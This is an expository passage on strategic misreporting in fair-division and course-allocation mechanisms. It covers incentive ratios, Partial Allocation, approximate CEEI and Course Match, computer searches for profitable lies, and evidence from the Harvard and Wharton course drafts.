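The bound of 2 also holds when people can lie about where one good ends and another begins. In cake cutting, people divide a single good, such as land, whose parts they may value differently. Suppose someone prefers the left half of a field, while her neighbour values all of it equally. If she claims to do the same, the computer treats the field as one uniform good and may happen to give her the left half.

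Bei and colleagues prove that maximising Nash welfare, which gives the CEEI allocation in their setting, has an incentive ratio of 2. They take the land a person gets by lying and keep the parts whose value she exaggerated least, until these are worth half of the total by her true values. If the organiser were dividing only this half and the other people's land, honesty would get her at least the value of that half. Adding the rest of the land cannot lower her utility under this rule, so honesty gets her at least half as much as the lie.

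Other fair rules can have lower or higher ratios. For two people, Bei and colleagues design an envy-free rule with a ratio of 4/3, compared with at least 3/2 for Nash welfare. If everyone must receive a single connected piece, the ratio of any envy-free rule grows in proportion to the number of people.

### Withholding goods to make honesty safe

Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed a rule in 2013 that removes the incentive to lie about a fixed list of divisible goods. Their Partial Allocation mechanism first computes the CEEI allocation and then gives each person only a fraction *y* of her bundle. It discards the rest. To find *y* for one person, multiply the other people's utilities under CEEI, and divide by the product of the utilities they would have if she were absent:

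y = (product of the others' utilities with her) / (product of the others' utilities without her).

Her final utility, *y* times her CEEI utility, equals the product of everyone's CEEI utilities divided by a number she cannot influence. CEEI chooses the allocation that maximises this product according to the reports, so she maximises her final utility by reporting honestly.

In the earlier two-person linear market, the first person values the goods at 0.6 and 0.4, and the second wants only good 1. Their CEEI utilities are 1/2 and 5/6, and each would get 1 if alone. The first person therefore keeps 5/6 of her bundle, and the second keeps half.

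| Rule | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| CEEI with honest reports | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Partial Allocation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Equal split of both goods | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mechanism discards 4/9 of good 1 and 1/6 of good 2. If the first person reports 0.9 and 0.1, as she did under CEEI, her utility falls to 0.37, so she no longer gains by lying. But both people would be better off with an equal split, which is also strategy-proof.

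Partial Allocation has a better worst-case guarantee than an equal split when there are many people. If each of *n* people wants a different good, an equal split gives everyone 1/*n* of their CEEI utility, while Partial Allocation discards nothing. In any market, Partial Allocation leaves everyone with at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of their CEEI utility. A person's bundle costs one budget at the shadow prices, so giving it to the others would raise the sum of the logarithms of their utilities by at most 1, and the fraction *y* that the person keeps is therefore at least e^(−1).

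In a large market where one person's bundle hardly affects prices, that rise is very close to 1, so everyone loses about 63 percent of their CEEI utility, no matter how many people join. Partial Allocation therefore discards most of the goods even in large markets where CEEI gives people hardly any reason to lie.

Bei and colleagues show how to withhold less by giving each person a fraction y^c of her bundle, with *c* between 0 and 1. They also prove a limit on what any deterministic rule with the same incentive ratio can guarantee.

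| *c* | Incentive ratio, at most | Share of CEEI utility everyone keeps, at least | Upper limit on any such guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CEEI) | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 61% | 71% |
| 1 (Partial Allocation) | 1 | 37% | 50% |

No deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone more than half of their CEEI utility (last row). In cake cutting, Partial Allocation becomes manipulable, with an incentive ratio between 1.44 and 2.72. A person can exaggerate the value of worthless land, hoping the organiser will discard that part. If the organiser chooses the discarded parts at random, honesty is again optimal on average.

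### How informative the worst case is

When goods are divisible and utilities are linear, no one can more than double their utility by lying. An organiser can rely on this bound without data on tastes or assumptions about what people believe.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their small constants that people have relatively little incentive to misreport. But anyone who knew how to double their utility by misreporting would have a strong incentive to do so. Chen and colleagues argue more convincingly that the extreme markets are unlikely and that a manipulator needs complete information about the others. The incentive ratio measures neither how likely a market is nor how much a manipulator knows. It is 1.44 for Cobb-Douglas utilities, even though the best lie in the replicated market with 200 people gains only 0.0002 percent.

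A lower ratio does not prove that a rule is harder to manipulate in practice. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) finds a ratio of 3/2 for the Probabilistic Serial mechanism when there are at least as many people as objects. It calls the market that reaches this ratio "rather pathological" and finds much smaller average gains in experiments.

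Chen and colleagues also simulated Fisher markets with 10, 20 or 30 people and 10 to 100 goods. They drew tastes and budgets at random, generated 100 markets of each size, and tried 1,000 random misreports by one person in each market. The largest gain was 15 percent, and in some cases none of the misreports was profitable.

These simulations probably understate the largest possible gains, because a random misreport is usually far from the truth, while the most profitable lie may be close to it. In the replicated Cobb-Douglas market with 20 people and two goods, only reported weights between about 0.73 and 0.75 are more profitable than the truth, so a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1 would be profitable about 2 percent of the time. With ten or more goods, a random report would have to be close to the truth on many weights at once to be profitable.

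## Searching for profitable misreports in real course data

A search for profitable misreports can start from a person's honest report, change it a little at a time and keep the changes that help, whereas Chen and colleagues drew misreports at random. Budish and colleagues ran this incremental kind of search on preferences that students had reported at three business schools, with about 150, 500 and 500 students. The theorem on strategy-proofness in the large gives no useful limit on the gain from misreporting at schools of this size.

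The main obstacle was computing time, because each trial misreport requires a new equilibrium. Suppose a school has 50 courses and 500 students. If the search raises or lowers one course rating at a time, it has 100 misreports to try for each student. Testing each on five random draws of the budgets requires 500 equilibria per student, or 250,000 for the whole school. At one minute per equilibrium, this first step of the search alone would take almost six months.

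Budish and colleagues prove that finding an approximate CEEI is as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case, even when students' preferences have the simple form that schools use in practice. Their algorithm therefore has no guarantee of speed, but it works well on real data.

### A faster way to clear the market

At each step, the older commercial algorithm tried many small changes to the prices, recalculated what every student would buy, and moved to the prices with the smallest clearing error. The new algorithm changes all the prices at once and continues even if the error grows for a while. It also adjusts the students' budgets, and this change mattered most.

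The organiser first draws a base budget for each student at random between 1.01 and 1.03. The computer may later raise or lower each budget by up to 0.01, so the final budgets lie between 1 and 1.04. It starts with all prices at zero and repeats three steps:

1. For each student, it lists the schedules she would buy at the different budgets within 0.01 of her base budget.
2. An integer program, which is an optimisation over whole-number choices, picks one schedule from each student's list. It makes the total number of excess and empty seats as small as possible, ignoring empty seats in free courses. If several solutions are equally good, it takes the one with the smallest total budgets.
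3. If no errors remain, the computer stops. Otherwise, it changes each course's price in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.002, a course that is three seats over capacity becomes 0.006 more expensive, and a course with a positive price and three empty seats becomes 0.006 cheaper.

The lists in step 1 are short because all prices are multiples of the step size, so a student's choice can change at only a few budgets. With a step size of 0.002, each list contains at most 11 schedules.

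Suppose a course has two seats and costs 1.020, and three students with base budgets of 1.012, 1.016 and 1.018 want it. None can afford it, so both seats stay empty. If their budgets were closer together, a small price cut could let all three into the course, although it has only two seats. The integer program can instead raise any two budgets to 1.020, which fills the course exactly.

Larger budget changes would make the market easier to clear but less fair. With no limit on the changes, the rule would become random serial dictatorship.

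Budish and colleagues compared the algorithms on data from a law school with about 500 students and two Ivy League business schools with several thousand students each. By the time their basic algorithm had cleared the market, the older algorithm's best clearing error was still above 30 on average. Changing all the prices at once without adjusting budgets gave smaller errors than the older algorithm on every dataset, but they were also still above 30 at that point. The final version saves more time by starting with larger price steps and skipping stretches in which nobody's demand changes. A later revision of *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary laptop can now find an equilibrium for a large business school in under ten minutes.

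The new algorithm left no clearing error on any of the real data, so schools no longer needed the later stages of the old system, which dealt with overfull courses and empty seats. No theorem guarantees that the new algorithm will always eliminate the error. In 10 of 12 datasets, average utility, weighted by students' budgets, was up to 11 percent higher than after the first two stages of the old system. In the other two, it was less than 1 percent lower.

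### How a lie can change a student's budget

The integer program also creates a new way to gain by misreporting. Under approximate CEEI with purely random budgets, a student's report can affect prices but not her own budget. With the integer program, her report helps determine which budget changes will clear the market, so she may be able to raise her own budget or lower a rival's, much as a worker can under Highsmith's rule for dividing tasks.

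Budish and colleagues ran their search on simplified versions of the real data to see how such lies work. In these versions, each student wants the five courses with the highest total rating, and no classes clash. The researchers then turned some of the lies they found into small examples.

In the first example, Alice and Bob both want only the last seat in a computing course. Suppose that course costs 1.020, a full economics course costs 0.010, and the base budgets are 1.022 for Alice and 1.018 for Bob. If both report honestly, the program can clear the market by giving the computing seat to either of them. Giving it to Alice requires smaller total budgets, so she gets it.

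Now Bob claims he would also like to take economics. If he doesn't get the computing seat, he can easily afford economics, which will then be one seat over capacity. The program can avoid this error only by giving Bob enough money for computing and cutting Alice's budget below 1.020. Bob's budget can't rise above 1.028, so after buying computing he has too little left for economics. He gets the computing seat he wanted, and the market clears.

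Bob's lie always helps him when economics is full or in excess demand. If it has one empty seat, the program may favour either student. Bob therefore doesn't need to know that economics will be exactly full, only that it tends to be cheap, which he could learn from past prices.

### When the protection against envy invites a lie

The "envy-free but for tie-breaking" (EF-TB) constraint blocks Bob's lie. It ranks students by their random base budgets and rules out any pair of schedules in which the higher-ranked student would prefer the other's schedule, or part of it, to her own. Alice has the higher base budget and would envy Bob's computing seat, so the program can't give it to him and leave her without one.

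Checking this constraint takes a lot of computation, because a school with 3,000 students has about 4.5 million pairs of students, and each student may have several possible schedules. In most rounds, the algorithm checks only the pairs for whom envy has already been a problem. It checks all pairs every tenth round and before accepting a final allocation. Checking fewer pairs, together with a quick test that rules out many cases of envy, makes each round about 300 times as fast.

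However, the constraint makes another lie profitable. In the second example, Alice and Bob again both want the last computing seat, but Alice wants even more to do independent research with her adviser. Research places are unlimited and therefore free, so she can take both. Bob's second choice really is economics, which is again full and cheap, so the easiest way for the program to clear the market is to give him the computing seat.

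Suppose Alice rates research at 10 and computing at 8, and has a higher base budget than Bob. If Bob gets the computing seat, Alice still has research, which she values more than Bob's schedule. She does not envy him under the EF-TB test, so the program can cut her budget and give him the seat.

If Alice lowers her rating of research to 5, she appears to envy Bob, because she rates the computing seat 8. The program must then let her have that seat if he would otherwise get it. She also keeps her research place, because it is free.

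Alice doesn't need to know her position in the ranking or exactly what others want. Rating research lower does her no harm as long as she still gets it, and it may win her a seat she would otherwise lose. Students could easily advise each other to give lower ratings to courses that always have room. This lie worked because of the constraint that Budish and colleagues had added to discourage misreporting.

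They responded with a stronger constraint, contested EF-TB. A course is contested if its price is above zero. The new constraint compares a student's schedule with everything she could put together from a lower-ranked student's courses and any free courses. If student *i* has a higher base budget than student *j*, it requires

uᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(S)

for every schedule *S* that contains only courses from *j*'s schedule aⱼ and courses with a price of zero. Here aᵢ is *i*'s own schedule and uᵢ is her reported utility.

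| Alice's ratings | Constraint | Her schedule without the seat | What the program compares it with | Can Bob take the seat from her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research 10, computing 8 | EF-TB | Research: 10 | Computing: 8 | Yes |
| Research 5, computing 8 | EF-TB | Research: 5 | Computing: 8 | No |
| Research 10, computing 8 | Contested EF-TB | Research: 10 | Computing and research: 18 | No |

With contested EF-TB, reporting honestly protects Alice as well as lying did. She could combine Bob's computing seat with a free research place, so the program takes into account that losing the seat would leave her worse off.

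Approximate CEEI with purely random budgets automatically satisfies contested EF-TB, because a student with a larger budget than another student can afford everything the other buys, and adding free courses doesn't raise the cost. The property can fail only because the new algorithm changes budgets in response to the reports. Contested EF-TB still allows the algorithm to reverse the order of two budgets, but only if the student with the higher base budget doesn't lose anything she would want.

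Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem differently in their market with random incomes. Their organiser also coordinates budgets, but each student's own chance of drawing any given budget is fixed beforehand, so her report can't improve her chance of a larger one.

### A lie that gets past the stronger constraint

The third example shows that contested EF-TB does not rule out every profitable lie. Many students, including Bob, want both economics and computing but prefer economics. Alice took economics last term and wants only the last computing seat. Economics is again full and very cheap.

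If everyone is honest, Bob may have enough money for both courses, and Alice then gets nothing. If she instead lists economics as her second choice, she takes a seat in economics whenever she misses computing, which puts economics over capacity. The program can prevent this by lowering Bob's budget until he can afford only economics, which leaves the computing seat for Alice. The constraint allows this even if Bob has the higher base budget, because he prefers economics to computing and so does not envy Alice.

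Alice risks being placed in a course she doesn't want, because the program may cut her budget if economics turns out to have one empty seat. Budish and colleagues expect this to reduce her chances only slightly, since the program could instead fill the seat by raising her budget just enough for her to afford both courses.

### How the search works

The full search used the students' original preferences, including timetable clashes and minimum numbers of units. Each school offered about 50 classes. The data came from autumn 2020 for the two larger schools, one of which is in the Ivy League, and from autumn 2021 for the small one. Searching schools larger than these would have taken too much computing time.

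The search uses hill-climbing, starting from a student's actual report, which it treats as her true preferences. For each course, it tries multiplying the rating by a fixed factor and dividing it by the same factor. It estimates how much she would gain from each change, adopts the best one, and repeats the process from the new report until no single change improves the average result.

Budish and colleagues repeated the search with factors of 16,000, 800, 40 and 2. Multiplying a course's rating by 16,000 in effect makes it more important than all the others together, while a factor of 2 may only swap its rank with that of a course the student likes about as much. To save time, they tested lies by several students in the same run, and they reshuffled the groups so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of one student's lie for the effect of another's.

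Each estimate of a lie's value used only five random draws. With so few draws, many useless lies look profitable by luck, so the team tested each promising lie again:

1. They ran it 33 more times and dropped it if it no longer gained anything on average.
2. They ran the remaining lies another 67 times and kept those whose gain was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.
3. They ran the survivors 100 more times and reported only those that were still significant.

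The third step matters because the search covered hundreds of students. At a school with 500 students, if one unprofitable misreport per student reached the second step, about 25 might pass it by chance. If the third step used only the new runs in its test, about one of those 25 would pass it too.

### What the student is assumed to know

Budish and colleagues ran the search under two assumptions about what a student knows. Under one, resampled randomness, she knows what everyone else has reported but not the base budgets the organiser will draw. A misreport *r* is profitable if it gives her a higher average utility over these draws than reporting her true type *t*, with the others' reports held fixed.

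With a resampled population, she doesn't know the others' exact reports either. For each run, the computer draws a new set of classmates from the real ones, with replacement. In a school of 500, a typical draw leaves out about 37 percent of the real students and includes some others more than once. Popular courses stay popular, but the number of students who want each one changes from draw to draw.

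The second assumption is close to the one behind SP-L, which also averages over independent draws of the other reports. But it gives the student more information than she would usually have, because she can tailor her lie to the actual mix of tastes at her school that term. Real students tend to see only summaries of past bids.

### What the search found

The team tested their algorithm with no envy constraint, with ordinary EF-TB and with contested EF-TB. As a benchmark, they also tested the Harvard Business School draft, which even a price taker can manipulate. The table gives the number of students with a statistically significant profitable lie, followed by their average gain in utility.

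| School | What is resampled | No envy constraint | EF-TB | Contested EF-TB | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 150 students | Randomness | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Small, about 150 students | Population | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy League, about 500 students | Randomness | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy League, about 500 students | Population | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
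| Other business school, about 500 students | Randomness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Other business school, about 500 students | Population | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

At two of the schools, the search found almost no profitable misreports under any version of approximate CEEI. The few it found may be false positives, since chance could produce about one per test at a school with 500 students.

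At the Ivy League school, by contrast, 21 students, or about 4 percent, could gain by misreporting when there was no envy constraint and randomness was resampled. Their average gain was 13.5 percent. Ordinary EF-TB reduced the number to 15 and the average gain to 8.5 percent, even though rules with this property are SP-L in theory. With contested EF-TB, only one student could gain, by 0.02 percent.

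Averaged over all students at this school, including those for whom the search found no profitable misreport, the gain from misreporting was about 0.6 percent with no constraint, about 0.3 percent with ordinary EF-TB, and about 5 percent under the Harvard draft.

Uncertainty about the other students made little difference to how many students could profit from misreporting. With no envy constraint, the number fell from 21 to 20 when the population was resampled, so most of these misreports did not depend on the others' exact reports. The average gain fell from 13.5 to 7.4 percent, but the size of this fall is uncertain because the standard errors were 3.6 and 1.4 percentage points.

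Budish and colleagues do not know why only this school was vulnerable. They point out that two of its courses were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' budgets. This fits the first two examples, in which a small change in budgets decides who gets a very expensive seat. Two terms of data from schools without such courses are not enough to tell whether those courses' high prices are the cause.

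The percentages are harder to interpret than the counts because they depend on the formula that turns a student's ratings into utilities. This formula adds a large bonus for a schedule that meets the required number of units. A 10 percent gain in calculated utility does not necessarily mean that the student considers the schedule 10 percent better.

### Lies that the search could miss

The results for the Harvard draft show that the search can find profitable lies when there are many of them, but they do not show how many it misses. A student can often manipulate the draft by moving one popular course up her list, which is the kind of change the search tries first. The search could miss a lie that works only if she changes two ratings at once, because neither change would help on its own.

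The search can also miss very small changes. In the Cobb-Douglas market with 20 people, halving the rating of good 1 would lower a person's reported weight from 0.75 to 0.60, far below the narrow range of profitable lies. A search whose smallest factor is 2 would therefore find no profitable lie, though the gain it missed would be tiny. With indivisible courses, small changes in a rating often don't affect the student's schedule at all, so missing them may matter less.

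The search can also miss profitable lies because it uses only five draws. A lie that helps in one draw out of ten has a 59 percent chance of showing no benefit in any of the five. Apart from possible false positives, the counts in the table are therefore better read as lower limits. This search rarely finds a profitable lie under contested EF-TB, but that does not prove such lies are rare.

The study also leaves open whether students could manipulate approximate CEEI with purely random budgets, the version to which the SP-L theorem most directly applies, because finding each equilibrium without budget adjustments took too long for the search. Budish and colleagues speculate that a lie like Alice's in the third example could still work. By asking for economics, she might raise its price slightly, which would make it harder for Bob to afford both courses and easier for her to get computing.

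### An earlier search with the opposite result

Wright and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, had already compared a version of approximate CEEI with the Harvard draft and found that the draft was much harder to manipulate. Participants in their study rate each other as possible teammates, so each is both a buyer and one of the goods.

They used two kinds of simulated preferences for groups of 20 people, and the rankings that 17 University of Michigan students gave one another in 1956. For each person they generated 25 misreports by swapping some of her ratings, and they ran each rule with eight random orders of the participants. The table shows the average of the largest gains they found, in utility.

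| Rule | Similar tastes, simulated | Scattered tastes, simulated | Michigan students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard draft, adapted for teams | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Approximate CEEI, adapted for teams | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Maximising total reported utility | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The adapted version of approximate CEEI was about as manipulable as a rule that maximises total reported utility. Yet Wright and Vorobeychik prove that it is SP-L, while the draft is not. With 17 or 20 participants, how rules behave in the limit is of little use for predicting which is easier to manipulate.

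Budish and colleagues mention the contrast with their own results but don't explain it. One likely reason is market size. In team formation there is only one unit of each "good", so a single report can change a teammate's price a lot. One student's report has less effect on the price of a course with 60 seats, because the course has many potential buyers.

Unlike approximate CEEI, the adapted rule also takes people in random order and lets each pick a team from the people still available. It does this because if Alice joins Bob's team, Bob must also join Alice's, and prices often can't make their choices match. A person who can't afford any team still gets her favourite remaining one, so prices and budgets don't fully determine what she receives.

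Finally, Wright and Vorobeychik measured gains ex post, whereas a student in the later search had to choose her misreport before the budgets were drawn. These differences make the 2015 results a poor guide to large schools, but the results are still a reason not to use approximate CEEI in very small groups just because it is SP-L.

### Independent checks and true preferences

Budish and colleagues presented their study at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in July 2023. Two of the five authors are directors of the company that sells the course allocation system, and a variant of the new algorithm is already in use. The team did publish evidence that earlier versions of its algorithm were manipulable. But the favourable result for contested EF-TB comes from three schools and one team, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

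A replication would be difficult because the data are private. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025) complain in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* that neither the data nor the software of Course Match, the commercial system based on approximate CEEI, is public. They have released data from their own survey of computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which covered 96 course sections for autumn 2024 and produced 700 usable responses. They also provide software that generates artificial students with similar tastes.

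Bissias and colleagues tested four other allocation rules on these data but did not search for profitable lies under approximate CEEI. Someone else could now do so. Their survey has an advantage over the ratings in the 2023 study, which came from students competing for real courses. No seats depended on the survey answers, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

The 2023 search treats each of those reports as the student's true preferences. If a student had already lowered her rating of a free course to gain an advantage, the search would take the lower rating as true and might find nothing left to gain. It would also measure gains incorrectly if her report contained mistakes.

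Such mistakes may well affect students more than strategic lies do. Soumalias and colleagues simulated a system that asks each student ten questions about which of two schedules she prefers, and uses the answers to correct errors in her ratings. It raised average utility by 7 to 11 percent compared with Course Match. The lies in the 2023 search would have raised a student's utility by about 0.6 percent on average, even at the vulnerable school with no envy constraint. The two studies measure utility differently, so the comparison is rough.

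## What participants do when they report

A computer search can find a profitable misreport that no student would think of, and students may misreport in ways that gain them nothing. To learn what students do, a researcher has to compare their reports with their true preferences, but schools normally record only the reports. Some of the best evidence comes from a school that collected both, under a rule that even a price taker can manipulate.

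### Two sets of rankings at Harvard Business School

Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-Unit Assignment Problem*, studied the Harvard Business School draft in 2005–2006, when about 900 second-year students chose ten courses each. In early May the school held a voluntary poll in which 460 students ranked their five favourite courses. No seats depended directly on the answers, although the school used them to adjust the size of some courses. In mid-May all students did a trial run of the draft, and in July they submitted the rankings that decided who got which seats. The following January, Budish and Cantillon ran another poll asking for true preferences and received 163 replies.

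After the trial run, students knew nearly everything they needed to manipulate the draft. The school published the enrolment in each course, printed the full courses in bold, and used asterisks to show how many times oversubscribed they were. A student could then take her true top ten courses, move those likely to run out ahead of the others, and otherwise keep her true order. Budish and Cantillon prove that in a large market this never leaves her worse off than an honest ranking, provided she is right about which courses run out.

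The July rankings differed from the May poll as this recipe predicts. Demand changed significantly for 41 of the 83 courses that appeared in both. Of the 47 courses that still had room in the trial run, 26 lost demand and none gained any. Of the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed, seven gained demand and none lost any.

Strategic ranking seems to explain this pattern better than word of mouth does. If students had come to like popular courses more because others liked them, the change should have lasted, but in January demand differed significantly from the May poll for only 13 of the 83 courses. The smaller January sample made differences harder to detect, which may explain part of the contrast with July. Even so, it is hard to see why students would have lost interest in so many unpopular courses by July and regained it by January.

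Budish and Cantillon also checked the 456 students who took part in both May and July. Assuming their May favourites were their true ones, 82 percent submitted July rankings consistent with a best response to everyone else's rankings. A student fails this test by ranking a popular favourite behind an unpopular course when doing so could lose them the seat. An honest student can pass by luck, so the 82 percent were not necessarily all strategic.

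The test found 97 such cases. In 59 of them, the May favourite was missing from the July ranking, probably because the student had changed her mind. About a third of the cases look like small strategic errors. Some students, for example, moved a course down because it had seemed safe in the trial run, but it filled up in July.

### What the misreports cost

To estimate the cost of this behaviour, Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft with 10,000 random orders of the students. They compared the July rankings with rankings that put each student's May favourites back on top. They had to keep the July order below the top five, so they probably underestimate how much students misreported. They also simulated random serial dictatorship, under which honesty is always optimal.

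| | Draft, if everyone were honest | Draft, as students used it | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (best possible: 5.5) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Much of the damage came from the most popular courses. Two courses made up half of students' true first choices but 68 percent of their submitted first choices. Both filled up in the first round, and about a quarter of their seats went to students who preferred some other course. A student who liked one of them best could not protect her chance of getting a seat, because she could not rank it any higher than first.

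About 45 percent of students were worse off than if everyone had been honest, and about 5 percent were better off. Whether the rest were better or worse off depends on how they value whole schedules and how they feel about risk. Budish and Cantillon also found mutually beneficial swaps that involved, on average, 84 percent of students and 15 percent of all seats. When they counted only the swaps most clearly due to strategic rankings, the share of seats fell to 6 percent.

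Most students had apparently already gained whatever they could by changing their own reports. The figures in the table therefore show what they lost because everyone else had done the same, rather than their regret.

The last column shows why it is a mistake to choose a rule only because nobody can manipulate it. Under random serial dictatorship, a lucky student picks her tenth course before an unlucky one picks her first, even if the lucky student barely wants that course and it is the other's favourite. Budish and Cantillon call this "callousness". Students did better under a draft, even though most of them appear to have manipulated it. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion and proposes a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour.

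### Bids that hide what students want

The evidence on bidding-points auctions is less direct, because a bid reflects both how much a student wants a course and what she expects others to bid. If she expects a low winning bid for her favourite course, she should bid just enough to get it and use her remaining points on other courses, because leftover points, unlike leftover money, are worthless.

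Azevedo and Budish count these auctions among the rules for which researchers have documented strategic misreporting in practice, citing work by Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver. The Wharton School used an auction with several rounds until 2013. As one would expect, its administrators worried about how easily students could manipulate the auction, and students reported low satisfaction with it.

In *Course Match*, a report on the system that replaced Wharton's auction, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare how often students envied each other under the two systems. They could not, because students' bids in the auction were unlikely to represent their true preferences. Wharton therefore could not use its years of bidding data to find out how well the auction had served those students.

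### Wharton's change of system

Wharton introduced Course Match, which is based on approximate CEEI, in autumn 2013. The system handles about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses each semester. Several training slides explained that students should report honestly because one student in 1,600 cannot move the price. They advised students to take the prices as given and report their true preferences, so that the system could buy them their best schedule.

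According to Azevedo and Budish, the better incentives were a key reason the school adopted the system. The administrators were not concerned that it was only strategy-proof in the large, and they valued the honest information about demand that they expected to receive.

Surveys before and after the change showed that students were much more satisfied with the new system and thought it was much fairer. Seats in expensive courses were also spread more evenly. In autumn 2012, under the auction, 32 percent of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses, while 5 percent got three or more. A year later, 13 percent got none and nobody got more than two.

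These results are good evidence that Wharton was right to replace its auction, but much weaker evidence that students reported honestly. A student can be satisfied with a system and still lower her rating of a course she expects to get anyway. Wharton also changed several things at once, including the form on which students reported their preferences, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of better incentives. Two of Course Match's evaluators, Eric Budish and Abraham Othman, had also helped develop the underlying method.

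### What happened after the computer found prices

The slides described a market in which each student gets the best schedule she can afford. The first stage of the original Course Match did this, but it usually left some courses overfull and others with empty seats. Two more stages dealt with these errors.

In the second stage, the computer repeatedly took the most overfull course and raised its price until half of the excess demand was gone. In the third stage, it gave each student 10 percent more money, which she could use only to add courses that still had empty seats. Second-year students went first. Within each year, the computer started with the students who had received the smallest random bonuses in their original budgets.

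| | Autumn 2013 | Spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,650 | 1,700 |
| Students whose schedule changed in the second stage | 381 | 327 |
| Students whose schedule changed in the third stage | 222 | 147 |

The third stage gives participants a reason to misreport even if they cannot influence prices. Suppose a second-year student has a budget of 5,000. She wants to take both finance, which costs 3,000, and negotiation, which costs 2,500. If she can have only one, she prefers negotiation.

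If she reports honestly, she gets negotiation, and the extra 500 does not help her because finance is full. But if she rates finance above negotiation, the computer first buys her finance. In the third stage she has 5,500 to spend, exactly enough for both courses, so she can add negotiation if it still has an empty seat when her turn comes. If it doesn't, she is left with only finance, which she likes less.

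The lie is risky, and the student would have trouble estimating her chances. In the spring 2014 run, seven servers searched for prices independently, and the school chose the best result. After the second stage, their solutions had between 67 and 106 empty seats in courses with positive prices, in a catalogue of 351 courses. She would have to guess which of these courses would have empty seats and whether anyone ahead of her would take them. In a much larger school, empty seats would be an even smaller share of the total, and more students would compete for them.

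Budish, Cachon and colleagues state that the system remains strategy-proof in the large after the third stage is added. The theorem about envy-freeness but for tie-breaking does not establish this, because students with smaller budgets choose first in the third stage, and a student with a larger budget may envy what they get. In 2023, a group that again included Budish and Othman acknowledged that the three-stage system had created some additional potential for manipulation. The table shows how many students the extra stages affected, but not how many could have gained by lying.

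### Honest students who report the wrong thing

Even a student who follows the school's advice may not manage to report her true preferences. On the Course Match form, she rates each course from 0 to 100. She can also add up to 200 points for any pair of courses she particularly wants to take together, or subtract up to 200 if she wants only one of them. Every course starts at zero, so the computer treats a course she overlooks as one she does not want. She also cannot report that three courses are worth more together than their ratings and pair adjustments imply.

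To help students check their ratings, the system lists schedules from best to worst according to those ratings. A student who dislikes the order can change her ratings. She is unlikely to spot every mistake this way, though, because the schedule she can eventually afford may be far down the list.

Before the switch, Wharton tested the form in the laboratory as part of a wider trial of approximate CEEI. Budish and Kessler (2022) examined whether real participants could describe their own preferences for course schedules well enough for the mechanism to work, in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*. The students rated courses and also chose directly between pairs of complete schedules. Those choices required no ratings or formula, so they provide an independent check on the reports.

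Students generally preferred their schedules under approximate CEEI to those from the points auction, and fewer envied another student. But mistakes in the reports did noticeable harm. A student whose ratings are wrong gets the best schedule within her budget for someone with slightly different tastes, and she may well prefer what the auction would have given her. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the form is good enough to improve on Wharton's old auction, but it does not show that the reports are accurate.

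In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, students gained 7 to 11 percent when software corrected their ratings, which gives a rough idea of how much rating errors matter. The software cannot remove every error, so the full loss may be larger.

### Why mistakes and lies are hard to tell apart

If a student gives a rating of 5 to an independent research project that is worth 10 to her, the school can't tell from the rating whether she was careless or strategic. She may have heard that a low rating for a course with unlimited places can help her win a contested seat, as it did for Alice in one of the examples the computer search found.

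Some errors are failed attempts at strategy. In early tests of the Course Match form, the adjustments for pairs of courses had no upper limit, and some students thought they could use them to get around the cap of 100 on a single course. They had not realised that only relative values matter. The designers added the limit of 200 partly to prevent this misunderstanding. A researcher could reasonably call these students' reports either mistaken or strategic.

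The problem carries over to any search that treats reports as true preferences. Suppose a student values two courses at 60 and 50 but accidentally swaps the numbers in her report. If a different report moved her from the first course to the second, the search would record a gain of 20 percent, but she would actually lose about 17 percent. A search can still show how easily the mechanism responds to changes in a report, but its estimate of what a particular student would gain is only as accurate as the report it started from.

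Budish and Cantillon could distinguish strategic misreporting from random mistakes at Harvard because they had a second set of rankings and a theory of what strategic students would do. The July rankings systematically favoured popular courses, which random mistakes should not do. This approach is harder to use with approximate CEEI because profitable lies follow no single pattern. Alice gained in one example by lowering her rating of a free course, and in another by listing a cheap course she did not want.

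### Whether students would use a small advantage

One can read this evidence as reassuring for approximate CEEI. Budish and colleagues worked on their new algorithm for over a year without predicting the manipulation they eventually found through their search. Students have less time and information, and even with the search, only a few had a profitable lie that could be found. If working out a lie takes an evening and will probably gain nothing, most students will sensibly not try.

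However, students don't each have to discover a trick, because once someone has found it, the others only need to hear about it. Budish and colleagues describe this manipulation as simple in hindsight, and "Give low ratings to courses that always have room" is easier to remember than the recipe for the Harvard draft. A student who follows this advice risks little as long as she still gets the course she rated low, so she might try it even if she doubts that it works. The small average gain over all students is a poor guide to how attractive the advice would be, because students who cared most about a very popular course would think about what they might gain themselves.

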